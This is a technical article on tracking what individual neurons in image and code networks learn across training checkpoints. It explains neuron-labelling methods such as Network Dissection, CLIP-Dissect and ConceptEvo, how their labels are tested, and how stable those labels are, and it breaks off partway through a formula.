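# Tracking what individual neurons learn during training with concept-based explanations

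## What it means to track a neuron's concept through training

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by passing numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what any one neuron will do, but many neurons in a finished network respond to things people have words for, such as dog faces, stripes or car wheels. Researchers have methods for attaching those words to neurons. Tracking a neuron's concept through training means applying such a method to copies of the network saved along the way, to find out when a neuron began to respond to, say, dog faces, what it responded to before, and whether it continued to respond to them.

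For example, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of scene in photographs from the Places365 dataset. They used 1,000 photographs of each kind and trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the whole set. The finished network's top prediction was correct 47.5% of the time.

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, so its layers slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector, or channel, is one neuron. Its activation for a photograph is a grid of numbers, high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Language models use a different design, the transformer. In a transformer, a neuron is one hidden unit of a component called the MLP block, and its activation is a single number at each position in the text.

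A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Khan and colleagues closely examined three, from the ends of epochs 0, 10 and 39. To find out what the neurons responded to, they used a probing dataset, a fixed collection of inputs shown to every checkpoint. Their probing dataset was Broden, an image collection with labels for objects, textures, colours and the like. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can recognise, such as "striped". They used Broden's labels as the concept set, the list of candidate names for what a neuron responds to. After the first epoch, the best match in the list for neuron 168, in the last group of layers, was "zigzagged". By epoch 10, the neuron had reached the concept it kept until training ended.

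Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define "concept" more broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. They include any reusable unit of information, even one that people have no name for. A tracker that picks labels from a list of words cannot find those unnamed units.

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated, such as cat faces and car bonnets, so a single label describes only part of what it responds to.

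### What a loss curve leaves out

Training software records a network's progress by plotting the loss step by step, usually next to the accuracy. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers, averaged over many examples.

Averaging the loss over all examples can hide abrupt changes in what a network learns. Suppose a skill matters for one example in a thousand, and the network suddenly acquires it, cutting the loss on those examples by 2. The overall loss falls by only 0.002, too little to notice on a plot. If the network acquires thousands of such skills at different times, the curve will look smooth even though it consists entirely of small steps. Barez and colleagues present this as one explanation of why loss curves are smooth while individual abilities often arrive suddenly. They also warn against reading a smooth curve as evidence that nothing abrupt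 happened.

There is some direct evidence that the loss can hide separate steps in learning. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss among several directions in which the weights moved, then grouped examples whose loss had changed in similar ways. In both synthetic arithmetic and English text, some groups matched interpretable breakthroughs that the total loss had obscured. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a more tentative observation from the language model BERT. One variant improved in separate jumps, first at using long stretches of context and then at using shorter ones, while its validation loss looked smooth.

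A flat curve can also hide changes inside the network. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, studied a language model for computer code at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. The loss there reached its floor within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons responding most to each piece of grammar was still changing at the end. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic fit their training examples early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then rather suddenly succeed. Researchers who analyzed the internals of such networks found that the mechanism behind this success had been growing steadily while the networks were still failing.

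With a record of neurons and their concepts, researchers could name changes like these and locate them in the network. In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV3 that first responded to dark backgrounds, later to dark-eyed circles, and finally to heads with a dark eye. They found this sequence important for recognising goldfinches, but a loss curve would not show it. The hope is to catch a failing run before it uses up its computing budget. Khan and colleagues want concept plots on the same dashboard as loss and accuracy, where a shrinking range of concepts would be a warning sign.

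A label describes what a neuron responds to, which may differ from what the network uses it for. Barez and colleagues would accept that a neuron stands for "blue" only if it is strongly active for blue, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the network's output towards or away from blue when someone changes its activation. Showing the network images can provide evidence on the first two conditions, but the third requires an experiment such as ablation, in which the researcher removes the neuron and measures what the network loses. Internal changes have sometimes come before changes in behaviour, but in nearly all these cases researchers found them by searching saved checkpoints after they knew how the run had ended. Predicting the outcome of a run still in progress is harder, and there is much less evidence that anyone can do it.

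### Three tasks for any tracker

Tracking a neuron's concept through training requires labelling the neuron at a given checkpoint, making checkpoints comparable, and telling real changes from noise in the method. Labelling is the most familiar of these tasks because a checkpoint is itself a network, so methods designed for finished networks work on it unchanged.

Neuron 168 at epoch 0 and neuron 168 at epoch 39 occupy the same slot in the same layer, so they are easy to match across checkpoints, but little else about the neuron stays fixed. In the one layer of the code model where Wilam measured the weights, the overall size of the three weight matrices grew by 81%, 89% and 83% over the main phase of training.

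Activation scales differ between neurons and also shift over time. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, a companion paper on measurement, points out that one neuron may ordinarily sit near 0 and another near 3, and that one may vary by tenths and another by tens. A rise of 0.5 is then large for one neuron and negligible for another. The usual remedy is to restate an activation $x$ in the neuron's own terms,

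$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the neuron's average activation on ordinary input and $\sigma_0$ is its spread. If the spread is 0.25, a rise of 0.5 counts as 2; if the spread is 10, it counts as 0.05. This makes neurons comparable with each other at one checkpoint, but it introduces a new difficulty between checkpoints, because $\sigma_0$ changes during training too. If a neuron's spread doubles while its response to stripes stays the same in raw terms, the standardised response halves, and the neuron appears to be losing its interest in stripes. Wilam therefore keeps both versions, using the raw one for the size of a response and the standardised one for which neurons carry it.

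What a neuron responds to also changes during training, which is what tracking is meant to capture. But this change makes earlier reference points unreliable. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly at one epoch may barely activate it some epochs later. Similarly, a small classifier trained to recognise a property from one checkpoint's activations will do worse on another's, since the network may have rearranged how it represents that property. Barez and colleagues call this the correspondence problem and consider it the main point on which methods for following a network over time differ.

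Between separate runs even the slot means nothing. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights going into neuron $i$, $a_i$ is the weight coming out of it, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swap neurons 114 and 168 together with their weights and the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the network behaves exactly as before. Nothing in the design favours one slot over another. The random starting weights and the course of training settle which neuron ends up with which role, and neuron 168 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 168 in the next. A network of a different design may not have a neuron 168 in that layer at all. This matters because people often want to compare runs, for instance to see which of two learning rates produced the better network.

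The solution is to identify neurons by what they respond to and place them all in a shared space, where neurons with similar responses lie close together. Park and colleagues' system, ConceptEvo, derives this space from images that excite the same neurons, while Concept-Monitor derives it from the meanings of words.

Noise can also change a neuron's label. Suppose a method labels each neuron with its highest-scoring concept, and for some neuron "striped" scores 0.21 and "zigzagged" 0.20. A tiny shift in the weights can flip the label although the neuron has hardly changed. A different choice of probing inputs can flip it even if the network hasn't changed at all. Wilam measured the effect of the inputs by generating two sets of test prompts from the same recipe and using both to read the same checkpoint. For a typical piece of Python grammar, the two lists of the 5% most responsive neurons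 overlapped by 0.84. Using one set on Monday's checkpoint and the other on Tuesday's would therefore have replaced 16% of the neurons on the list even if training had stopped in between. A difference between checkpoints is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds this noise floor, and Wilam complains that published neuron readings generally don't include one.

### From training monitors to concept trackers

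Tools for inspecting a network during training predate concept tracking. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) was designed to show individual layers during training, because loss and accuracy curves show only the global trend. The system samples small patches of the training images and records how strongly each filter (the paper's word for a channel) responds. For each patch, it rescales a layer's responses to add up to 1 and computes their perplexity, a measure of how evenly the response is spread across the filters. The perplexity is 1 if a single filter responds and equals the number of filters if all respond equally. A histogram of these values shifts to the left as a layer becomes more selective, and once it stops shifting, the layer is stable enough to inspect. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer had reached that point after 300 training steps. Another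 view of that layer after 100 steps showed that 10 of its 20 filters barely responded to anything, a sign that the layer was larger than necessary.

DeepEyes also draws a map that places filters with similar responses close together and colours each filter by the class of image that activates it most. Pezzotti and colleagues recognised that this class can differ from the concept the filter detects. One filter in their introductory example responds to both eyes and portholes, in pictures of cats and rockets, so neither "cat" nor "rocket" describes what it detects. The system shows the image patches to the user, who has to name the concept.

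*Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents DGMTracker, a tool that plots activations, gradients (which determine how training changes each weight) and weights over time in networks that generate images. In the strongest example, an expert used it to find out why a network kept failing, with a loss that stopped being a valid number, in one run at step 24,397. The expert found a spike in the loss 13 steps earlier, traced it to a sudden jump in one layer, and saw that a single picture with a very green background had set it off. Replacing the picture only postponed the failure until around step 300,000, when a picture of a plane against a blue sky caused another. The underlying cause was an exponential function in the network's design that amplified small increases, and training succeeded once the expert replaced it. DGMTracker named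 no concepts, and raw activations can be enough for this kind of fault-finding, so a concept tracker has to offer something more. Storing everything from the expert's run would have taken over 5 terabytes, which Liu and colleagues cut to 6.25 gigabytes by keeping selected snapshots and recomputing activations when needed.

Other systems of the period had similar aims. *DeepTracker* (2018) linked weights, validation images and training steps in one cube-shaped display. DeepView, according to the survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), replaced the loss with two measures of its own, one for how neurons evolve and one for their activation maps. None of these tools labeled a neuron with a concept such as "dog face" and tracked that label across checkpoints.

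ConceptEvo, first posted in 2022, and Concept-Monitor, from 2023, followed concepts in image classifiers. By 2026 much of the work had moved to language models, partly because projects such as Pythia had published families of models with their intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could study a large training run without paying for one. Many researchers had also turned from neurons to learned features, which are directions in a layer's activations spread over many neurons, partly because so many neurons are polysemantic. Some work still follows individual neurons. Wilam's study of the code model, for example, tracks all 147,456 of its MLP neurons across 35 checkpoints.

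## How a neuron is given a concept label at one checkpoint

To label a neuron, a method compares how strongly the neuron responded to each image in the probing dataset with whether a given concept is present in that image. The label is the concept whose presence best matches the neuron's responses. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) fitted the label evaluations of 19 earlier studies into this scheme. The studies differed in where they got their concept information, how they measured the match, which images they used, and whether they compared whole images or smaller pieces. Each choice also affects how easily a label can change between checkpoints even if the neuron has not.

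### Network Dissection

For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built Broden, a dataset of labelled concepts, by merging five image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Textures and scenes have one label for the whole image, and a program added a colour name to every pixel. A pixel on a black cat's leg is therefore labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The method tests each neuron against about 1,200 concepts.

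It begins by running every Broden image through the network and collecting the neuron's activation maps. For neuron $k$ it then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of all the values in those maps exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

Activation maps are much coarser than photographs, so the method enlarges each map to the size of the annotated image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$. The annotators' outlines supply a matching mask $L_c(x)$ for each concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, summed over the images:

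$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept "dog" covers 3,000, and they overlap in 400. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this neuron counts as a dog detector. If several concepts exceed the threshold, the neuron is labeled with the one that has the highest IoU.

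A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because the mask contains only the neuron's strongest responses. If all 1,000 of its pixels lay on dogs, the IoU would still be only 0.33. For a concept that covers 10% of all pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels can't score much above 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked.

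The threshold $T_k$ helps with tracking because growth in the scale of a neuron's activations can't change its label. If training doubles them all, $T_k$ doubles too and the mask stays the same. However, every neuron that responds at all gets a mask, even one with random starting weights, and some concept will always match that mask best. Only the IoU cut-off of 0.04 prevents such a neuron from getting a meaningless label. A neuron whose IoU hovers around the cut-off will therefore appear to gain and lose its concept repeatedly.

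To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 highly activating image patches for each neuron of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained on scenes, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people had been able to describe, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by people. Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. A neuron whose concept is missing from Broden gets a low score or the name of something related. For example, an AlexNet neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines" got the label "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues also applied the method to snapshots from training, where a neuron could pass through a stage that Broden has no word for.

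### CLIP-Dissect

Adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this work by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers. Its training made these lists closer for matching pairs than for mismatched ones, so CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any image.

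CLIP-Dissect takes a network, $N$ probing images and $M$ candidate concepts, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Compute CLIP's list $I_i$ for every image and $T_j$ for every concept, and fill a table with their inner products, $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$. Column $j$ then records how well concept $j$ fits each image.
2. Run the same images through the network being studied. Average each of neuron $k$'s activation maps into a single number, which gives a list $q_k$ of $N$ responses.
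3. Compare $q_k$ with every column of the table, and label the neuron with the concept whose column is most similar.

The images don't need labels, because CLIP supplies the information that annotators supplied for Broden. Researchers can therefore use any collection of images and change the concept set by editing a text file. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The method can even identify concepts that don't appear in the probing images. When those images came from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds.

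Much depends on how step 3 measures similarity. An obvious choice is the cosine,

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \frac{P_{:,m} \cdot q_k}{\|P_{:,m}\|\,\|q_k\|},$$

where $P_{:,m}$ is the column for concept $t_m$. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the final layer of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Each neuron in that layer stands for a known class, so there is a right answer. The cosine found it for 15.9% of the neurons. Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron.

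Their preferred measure, soft-WPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), was right for 95.0%. It first converts CLIP's scores for an image into probabilities that add up to 1 across the concepts, $p(t_m \mid x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(aP_{i,:})_m$, with $a = 10$. The similarity is then

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + w_{ik}\,(p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t_m).$$

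The weight $w_{ik}$ is the probability that image $i$ shows whatever neuron $k$ responds to. It is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. An image with weight 0 contributes $\log 1 = 0$, so only the top hundred count. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$, penalises concepts that would suit almost any neuron. The method estimates $p(t_m)$ by averaging how well the concept fits the top images of each neuron in the layer.

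That average makes a neuron's label depend partly on the rest of its layer, which is a problem for tracking. If many other neurons begin responding to dogs between two checkpoints, the penalty on "dog" grows, and a neuron whose activations haven't changed may switch from "dog" to "puppy". Keeping $p(t_m)$ at its value from one reference checkpoint would prevent this.

A later variant, cosine cubed, has no such term. It shifts and scales both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry, and takes the cosine of the results:

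$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \frac{\bar{q}_k^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,m}^{\,3}}{\|\bar{q}_k^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar{P}_{:,m}^{\,3}\|}.$$

Cubing turns a response 3 standard deviations above the average into 27, and a response 0.5 standard deviations above it into 0.125. The strongest responses therefore dominate without a fixed limit of a hundred images.

CLIP-Dissect also inherits CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP judges the image as a whole, and step 2 reduces each activation map to one number, so the method ignores where in the image the neuron responded. It labelled a neuron that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that probably detects blue "underwater". In a tracking plot, a switch from "zebra" to "striped" might look like a neuron moving from an animal to a texture, even if it had detected stripes all along. For a neuron that responds to white backgrounds, the method missed the background. Oikarinen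 and Weng also expect trouble with specialised material that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images.

Two evaluators judged whether the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons matched each neuron's ten most activating images. With "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average score was 0.655. It ranged from 0.41 in one of ResNet-18's middle groups of layers to about 0.8 in the first layer of both networks. Oikarinen and Weng also examined less activating images for some of the most interpretable neurons. The labels fit images from the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label.

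Speed is a strong reason to use CLIP-Dissect for tracking neurons during training. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, while Network Dissection took over four hours on the same hardware. At those rates, labelling 40 checkpoints would take about two and a half hours with CLIP-Dissect and nearly a week with Network Dissection.

### Logical formulas and free text

Many neurons respond to something that no single word in the concept set captures. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps Network Dissection's masks and IoU score but allows labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so at each step the method extends its ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten highest-scoring results.

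In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that listed pitches, courts and baseball fields reached 0.17, which showed that the neuron detected sports fields in general. Other formulas need a person to interpret them. Mu and Andreas worked out that a neuron labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

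Long formulas are a drawback for tracking because many of them probably score almost the same, so one clause could easily replace another even if the neuron hasn't changed. The search is also slow, taking well over 14 hours for the five layers in Oikarinen and Weng's timing comparison.

MILAN, the method that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, needs no concept set at all. It takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, marks the regions where the neuron responded, and writes a description of what they have in common. If $E$ stands for those regions, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

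$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. Subtracting the second term steers the search away from vague descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues estimated both probabilities with models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 neurons.

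On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN's descriptions matched human ones better than Network Dissection's labels did, scoring 0.35 against 0.25 on a measure of similarity in meaning. MILAN made some odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and it sometimes used generic phrases like "similar color patterns". Anyone using it to track a neuron would also have to decide whether "dog faces" at one checkpoint and "heads of dogs" at the next describe the same thing.

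### Testing whether the labels are right

A common way to test a label is to show people the neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits, but this catches only some errors. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs but no other animals. The label "animal" passes the test because it fits all of the top images, even though it is too broad. The reverse test is to show the network pictures of the labelled concept and check that the neuron responds. The label "dog" passes this test because the neuron responds to dogs, even though the label is too narrow. A measure such as IoU penalises both errors. In a six-image example, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

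They turned this idea into two sanity checks for measures of label quality. Starting from a neuron's correct concept, they either removed half of its positive labels at random or added false ones until it had twice as many. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They tested 18 measures on vision and language models, and a measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons. Only five passed: correlation, cosine, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. The share of top images that fit the concept never dropped when they added false labels. The share of concept images that activate the neuron dropped for only 46% of neurons when they removed correct labels.

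WPMI, the measure from which Oikarinen and Weng derived soft-WPMI, passed with some settings and failed with others. This favours Network Dissection's IoU in principle, but the measure is only one part of a labelling method. For a scene classifier's output neurons whose class names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%.

Cosine similarity passed the sanity checks even though it had done badly inside CLIP-Dissect, possibly because the checks used true yes-or-no labels instead of CLIP's estimates. But it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, which is a problem for tracking because that average can drift during training. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the average first. It was also the best of all the measures at picking out the correct labels of neurons with known functions.

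*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels on new images by having an image generator draw each label and comparing the neuron's responses to these pictures with its responses to ordinary photographs. The main score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does, so a meaningless label should get about 0.5. In the second-to-last layers of six networks, CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65. Kopf and colleagues point out that phrases like "white areas" are hard to draw, which probably lowered MILAN's scores. All the methods did worse in earlier layers.

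*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind in the labelling itself. The method keeps only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times the median, which it treats as a sign of a clear preference. It takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the regions where the neuron responded, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to propose two concepts for each group. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept. A concept's activation rate is the share of its pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing images do. For one ResNet-18 neuron, a label about small round beards had a rate of 0.26 and one about a dense curly coat had 0.98, so the method would keep only the second.

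In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 45.01% for Network Dissection. The comparison favors the new method because they discarded its low-scoring labels and then recalculated the average. Without this verification step, the average was 72.87%, so verification accounts for nearly half of the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect. Some of the rest may come from leaving out neurons with no clear preference. CLIP-Dissect's rate is still far above the 1% chance that an ordinary probing image passes the threshold.

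The activation rate is also one of the measures that failed the sanity checks, because it can't detect a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of dalmatians will activate it every time, so the label "dalmatian" would get a perfect activation rate. CoSy's scores have the same bias.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used pictures from Google Images instead of generated ones. They studied a layer of 64 neurons in a network trained on ten kinds of scene, and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures found by searching for it activated the neuron. Their own method, Concept Induction, searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for one that covers the images that activate a neuron and excludes those that don't, but it needs images with human labels. It produced 19 confirmed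 labels. CLIP-Dissect gave the layer 22 different labels, of which 5 were confirmed. Even a confirmed label could be too narrow. The neuron labelled "cross_walk" responded to 89% of crosswalk pictures, but also to 29% of the pictures found by searching for other labels.

### Labels that flip when the neuron has not changed

A tracker compares labels, so the labels must also be stable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured stability with the bootstrap. They drew 100 new probing datasets from the original, each the same size as the original. They drew with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some images and left out about 37% of the original images. They then labelled the neurons once with each dataset. The network stayed the same, so any change in a neuron's label came from the choice of images.

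On ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label appeared in an average of 66.9% of the runs with CLIP-Dissect and 79.2% with Network Dissection. The results varied considerably by network type.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer for images) | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 53.7% | 27.8% |

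Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be more stable because it uses the location of the neuron's response. The ConvNeXt result shows that using location does not guarantee stability. A stable label can also be wrong, since a method that called every neuron "sky" would score 100% for stability.

Most of these rates are low enough to cause many false changes in a tracking plot. If a neuron's most frequent label comes up in 66.9% of runs, two independent draws of images would give it different labels between 44% and 55% of the time, depending on how the remaining runs are split among other labels. A tracker that used new images at every checkpoint would therefore report a change of label about half the time, even if the neuron had stopped changing. Using the same images throughout removes this source of error, but a label with a close runner-up can still change after a small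 change in the weights.

More images help, but slowly. For several common measures, Yan and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a concept's score on the probing images and its true score. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the gap stays below

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every concept in a set of $|C|$ concepts at once. Halving the possible error takes four times as many images. For IoU, $n$ counts only the images where the neuron is active or the concept is present, so rare concepts are especially uncertain. With 1,200 concepts, 2,000 such images and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.05, which is larger than Network Dissection's entire cut-off of 0.04. This is a worst-case guarantee for whole images, and typical errors should be smaller.

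Yan and colleagues therefore propose giving each neuron a set of labels. Their method adds concepts, starting with the most frequent, until they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, covering 90% of the runs required an average of 3.11 concepts per neuron with CLIP-Dissect and 2.08 with Network Dissection. The extra computation is modest because the network processes the images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

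With such sets, a tracker could ignore a switch from "striped" to "zigzagged" if both concepts were already in the neuron's set at the earlier checkpoint. It could also plot one fixed concept's score over time, showing a gradual decline that would not appear in a list of top-scoring labels until another concept overtook it. The sets come with a statistical guarantee of containing the right concept, but only if that concept is in the concept set and its true score is clearly higher than every other. A polysemantic neuron that responds equally to cat faces and car bonnets has no clear highest-scoring concept, so its label may alternate between the two throughout training.

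## Building a shared map from neurons that respond to the same images

ConceptEvo avoids unstable labels by comparing neurons without naming them. Park and colleagues assume that two neurons probably detect the same thing if the same photographs activate them most strongly, even if the neurons belong to different networks. Their system places every neuron from every checkpoint on one map, where neurons with similar top photographs lie close together. If a neuron moves between two checkpoints, its concept has probably changed.

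Park and colleagues built the map from a single network, the base model. They used a fully trained VGG19, a convolutional classifier with 19 layers, because they wanted a network that already detected a broad range of concepts. The other networks they placed on the map were trained on the same ImageNet images, which gives the system a basis for comparing them.

### Placing the base model's neurons

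For each neuron in the base model, ConceptEvo collects the ten images that produce the highest peak anywhere in the neuron's activation map. Using the peak helps with small objects, because a wheel in one corner of a photograph can produce a high peak but might barely raise the map's average, which is the measure CLIP-Dissect uses. Park and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 images per neuron and found that ten gave the most coherent clusters.

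ConceptEvo then pairs neurons that share top images. Suppose a photograph of a parked car is in the top ten of neurons A, B, C and D. ConceptEvo shuffles the four, for example into the order C, A, D, B, and records the neighbouring pairs (C, A), (A, D) and (D, B). It repeats this 10,000 times for every image, so neurons that share more top images are paired more often. Images that excite only a few neurons have the most influence, because any two neurons in a list of $m$ are neighbours in $2/m$ of the shuffles. A and B are paired about 5,000 times if the list has four neurons, but only about 200 times if it has a hundred.

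Each neuron $n$ has an embedding $v_n$, a list of 30 numbers that gives its position on the map. The numbers start at random values, and ConceptEvo adjusts them using the recorded pairs. The procedure resembles word2vec, which learns positions for words from the words that appear near them in text. Here neurons take the place of words, and images take the place of sentences. The system minimises

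$$J_1 = -\sum_{(n,m)\in D}\Bigl(\log\sigma(v_n\cdot v_m) + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\bigl(1-\sigma(v_n\cdot v_r)\bigr) + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\bigl(1-\sigma(v_m\cdot v_r)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $D$ is the collection of pairs, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $r$ runs over $R = 3$ neurons drawn at random for each pair. The term with $v_n \cdot v_m$ rewards a large inner product between paired neurons, which pulls them together. The terms with $v_r$ penalise a large inner product with random neurons, which pushes them apart. Without that push, the system could make the loss as small as it liked by sending every neuron off in the same direction.

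For a single pair, gradient descent moves $v_n$ in the direction

$$\bigl(1-\sigma(v_n\cdot v_m)\bigr)\,v_m - \sum_{r=1}^{R}\sigma(v_n\cdot v_r)\,v_r.$$

When the inner product of $n$ and $m$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the pull towards $m$ is strong. When the inner product reaches 3, $\sigma$ is about 0.95 and the pull is almost gone. A neuron with several unrelated groups of partners is pulled towards all of them and settles between them.

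### Using images to place other checkpoints

These pairs involve only the base model's neurons, so they can't place a neuron from another network, or even from an earlier checkpoint of VGG19. ConceptEvo gets around this by giving the images positions too. It looks for image embeddings $v_x$ whose averages reproduce the neuron embeddings it has just learned. If $X_n$ is the set of top images for neuron $n$, the approximation is

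$$v'_n = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x\in X_n} v_x,$$

and the system adjusts the image embeddings to minimise

$$J_2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n \|v'_n - v_n\|^2.$$

An image that appears in only one neuron's top ten moves towards that neuron's position. An image in the top ten of both a wheel neuron and a road neuron moves towards both, which makes sense because it probably shows a wheel and a road.

ConceptEvo places a neuron from any other checkpoint at the average of its ten top images' embeddings. Here is a small example with three images per neuron and two coordinates instead of 30. At epoch 2, a neuron's top images are a bicycle at (3, 0), a clock at (0, 3) and a dinner plate at (−3, 3), so the neuron goes at their average, (0, 2). By epoch 20, its top images are the same bicycle, a car at (4, 1) and a lorry at (5, −1), which moves the neuron to (4, 0). If the base model's wheel neurons lie around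 (4, 0), a reader of the map would conclude that the neuron has moved from round objects in general to the wheels of vehicles.

Averaging is meant to keep what the images have in common and cancel the rest. Cars come in different colours and stand in front of different buildings, so Park and colleagues expect those details to point in different directions and roughly cancel. With ten images the cancellation is only partial. If the unrelated content of each image adds an independent random shift of length $s$, the average still has a shift of about $s/\sqrt{10}$, or $0.32s$. Content that all the images share doesn't cancel at all, so if all ten cars are on roads, the average contains the road as well as the wheel.

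ConceptEvo does most of its computation only once. VGG19 has 5,504 channels in its convolutional layers, so with ten images each, one round of shuffles yields up to about 55,000 pairs, and 10,000 rounds yield up to about 550 million. ConceptEvo doesn't repeat this for a new checkpoint. It runs the images through the network, picks each neuron's top ten and takes averages, so following a run over many epochs takes little computation beyond running the images.

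For display, the system reduces the 30 coordinates to two with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together while preserving the overall layout. Users can also view cropped patches from the images that activate a neuron most. On the two-dimensional plots, Park and colleagues saw a network trained with too high a learning rate lose most of its concepts, and an overfitted network change its concepts slowly.

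### How much a change of concept matters for a class

A neuron can move far on the map without affecting any particular prediction. Park and colleagues therefore added a score for how much a neuron's change between two epochs, $t$ and $t'$, contributes to recognising a given class. For example, they score how much a neuron's shift from responding to the eyes of furry animals to responding to human necks contributes to recognising the class "bow tie".

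For each image $x$ of the class, the calculation starts with the change in the neuron's activation map,

$$\Delta Z_n(x) = Z_n^{t'}(x) - Z_n^{t}(x),$$

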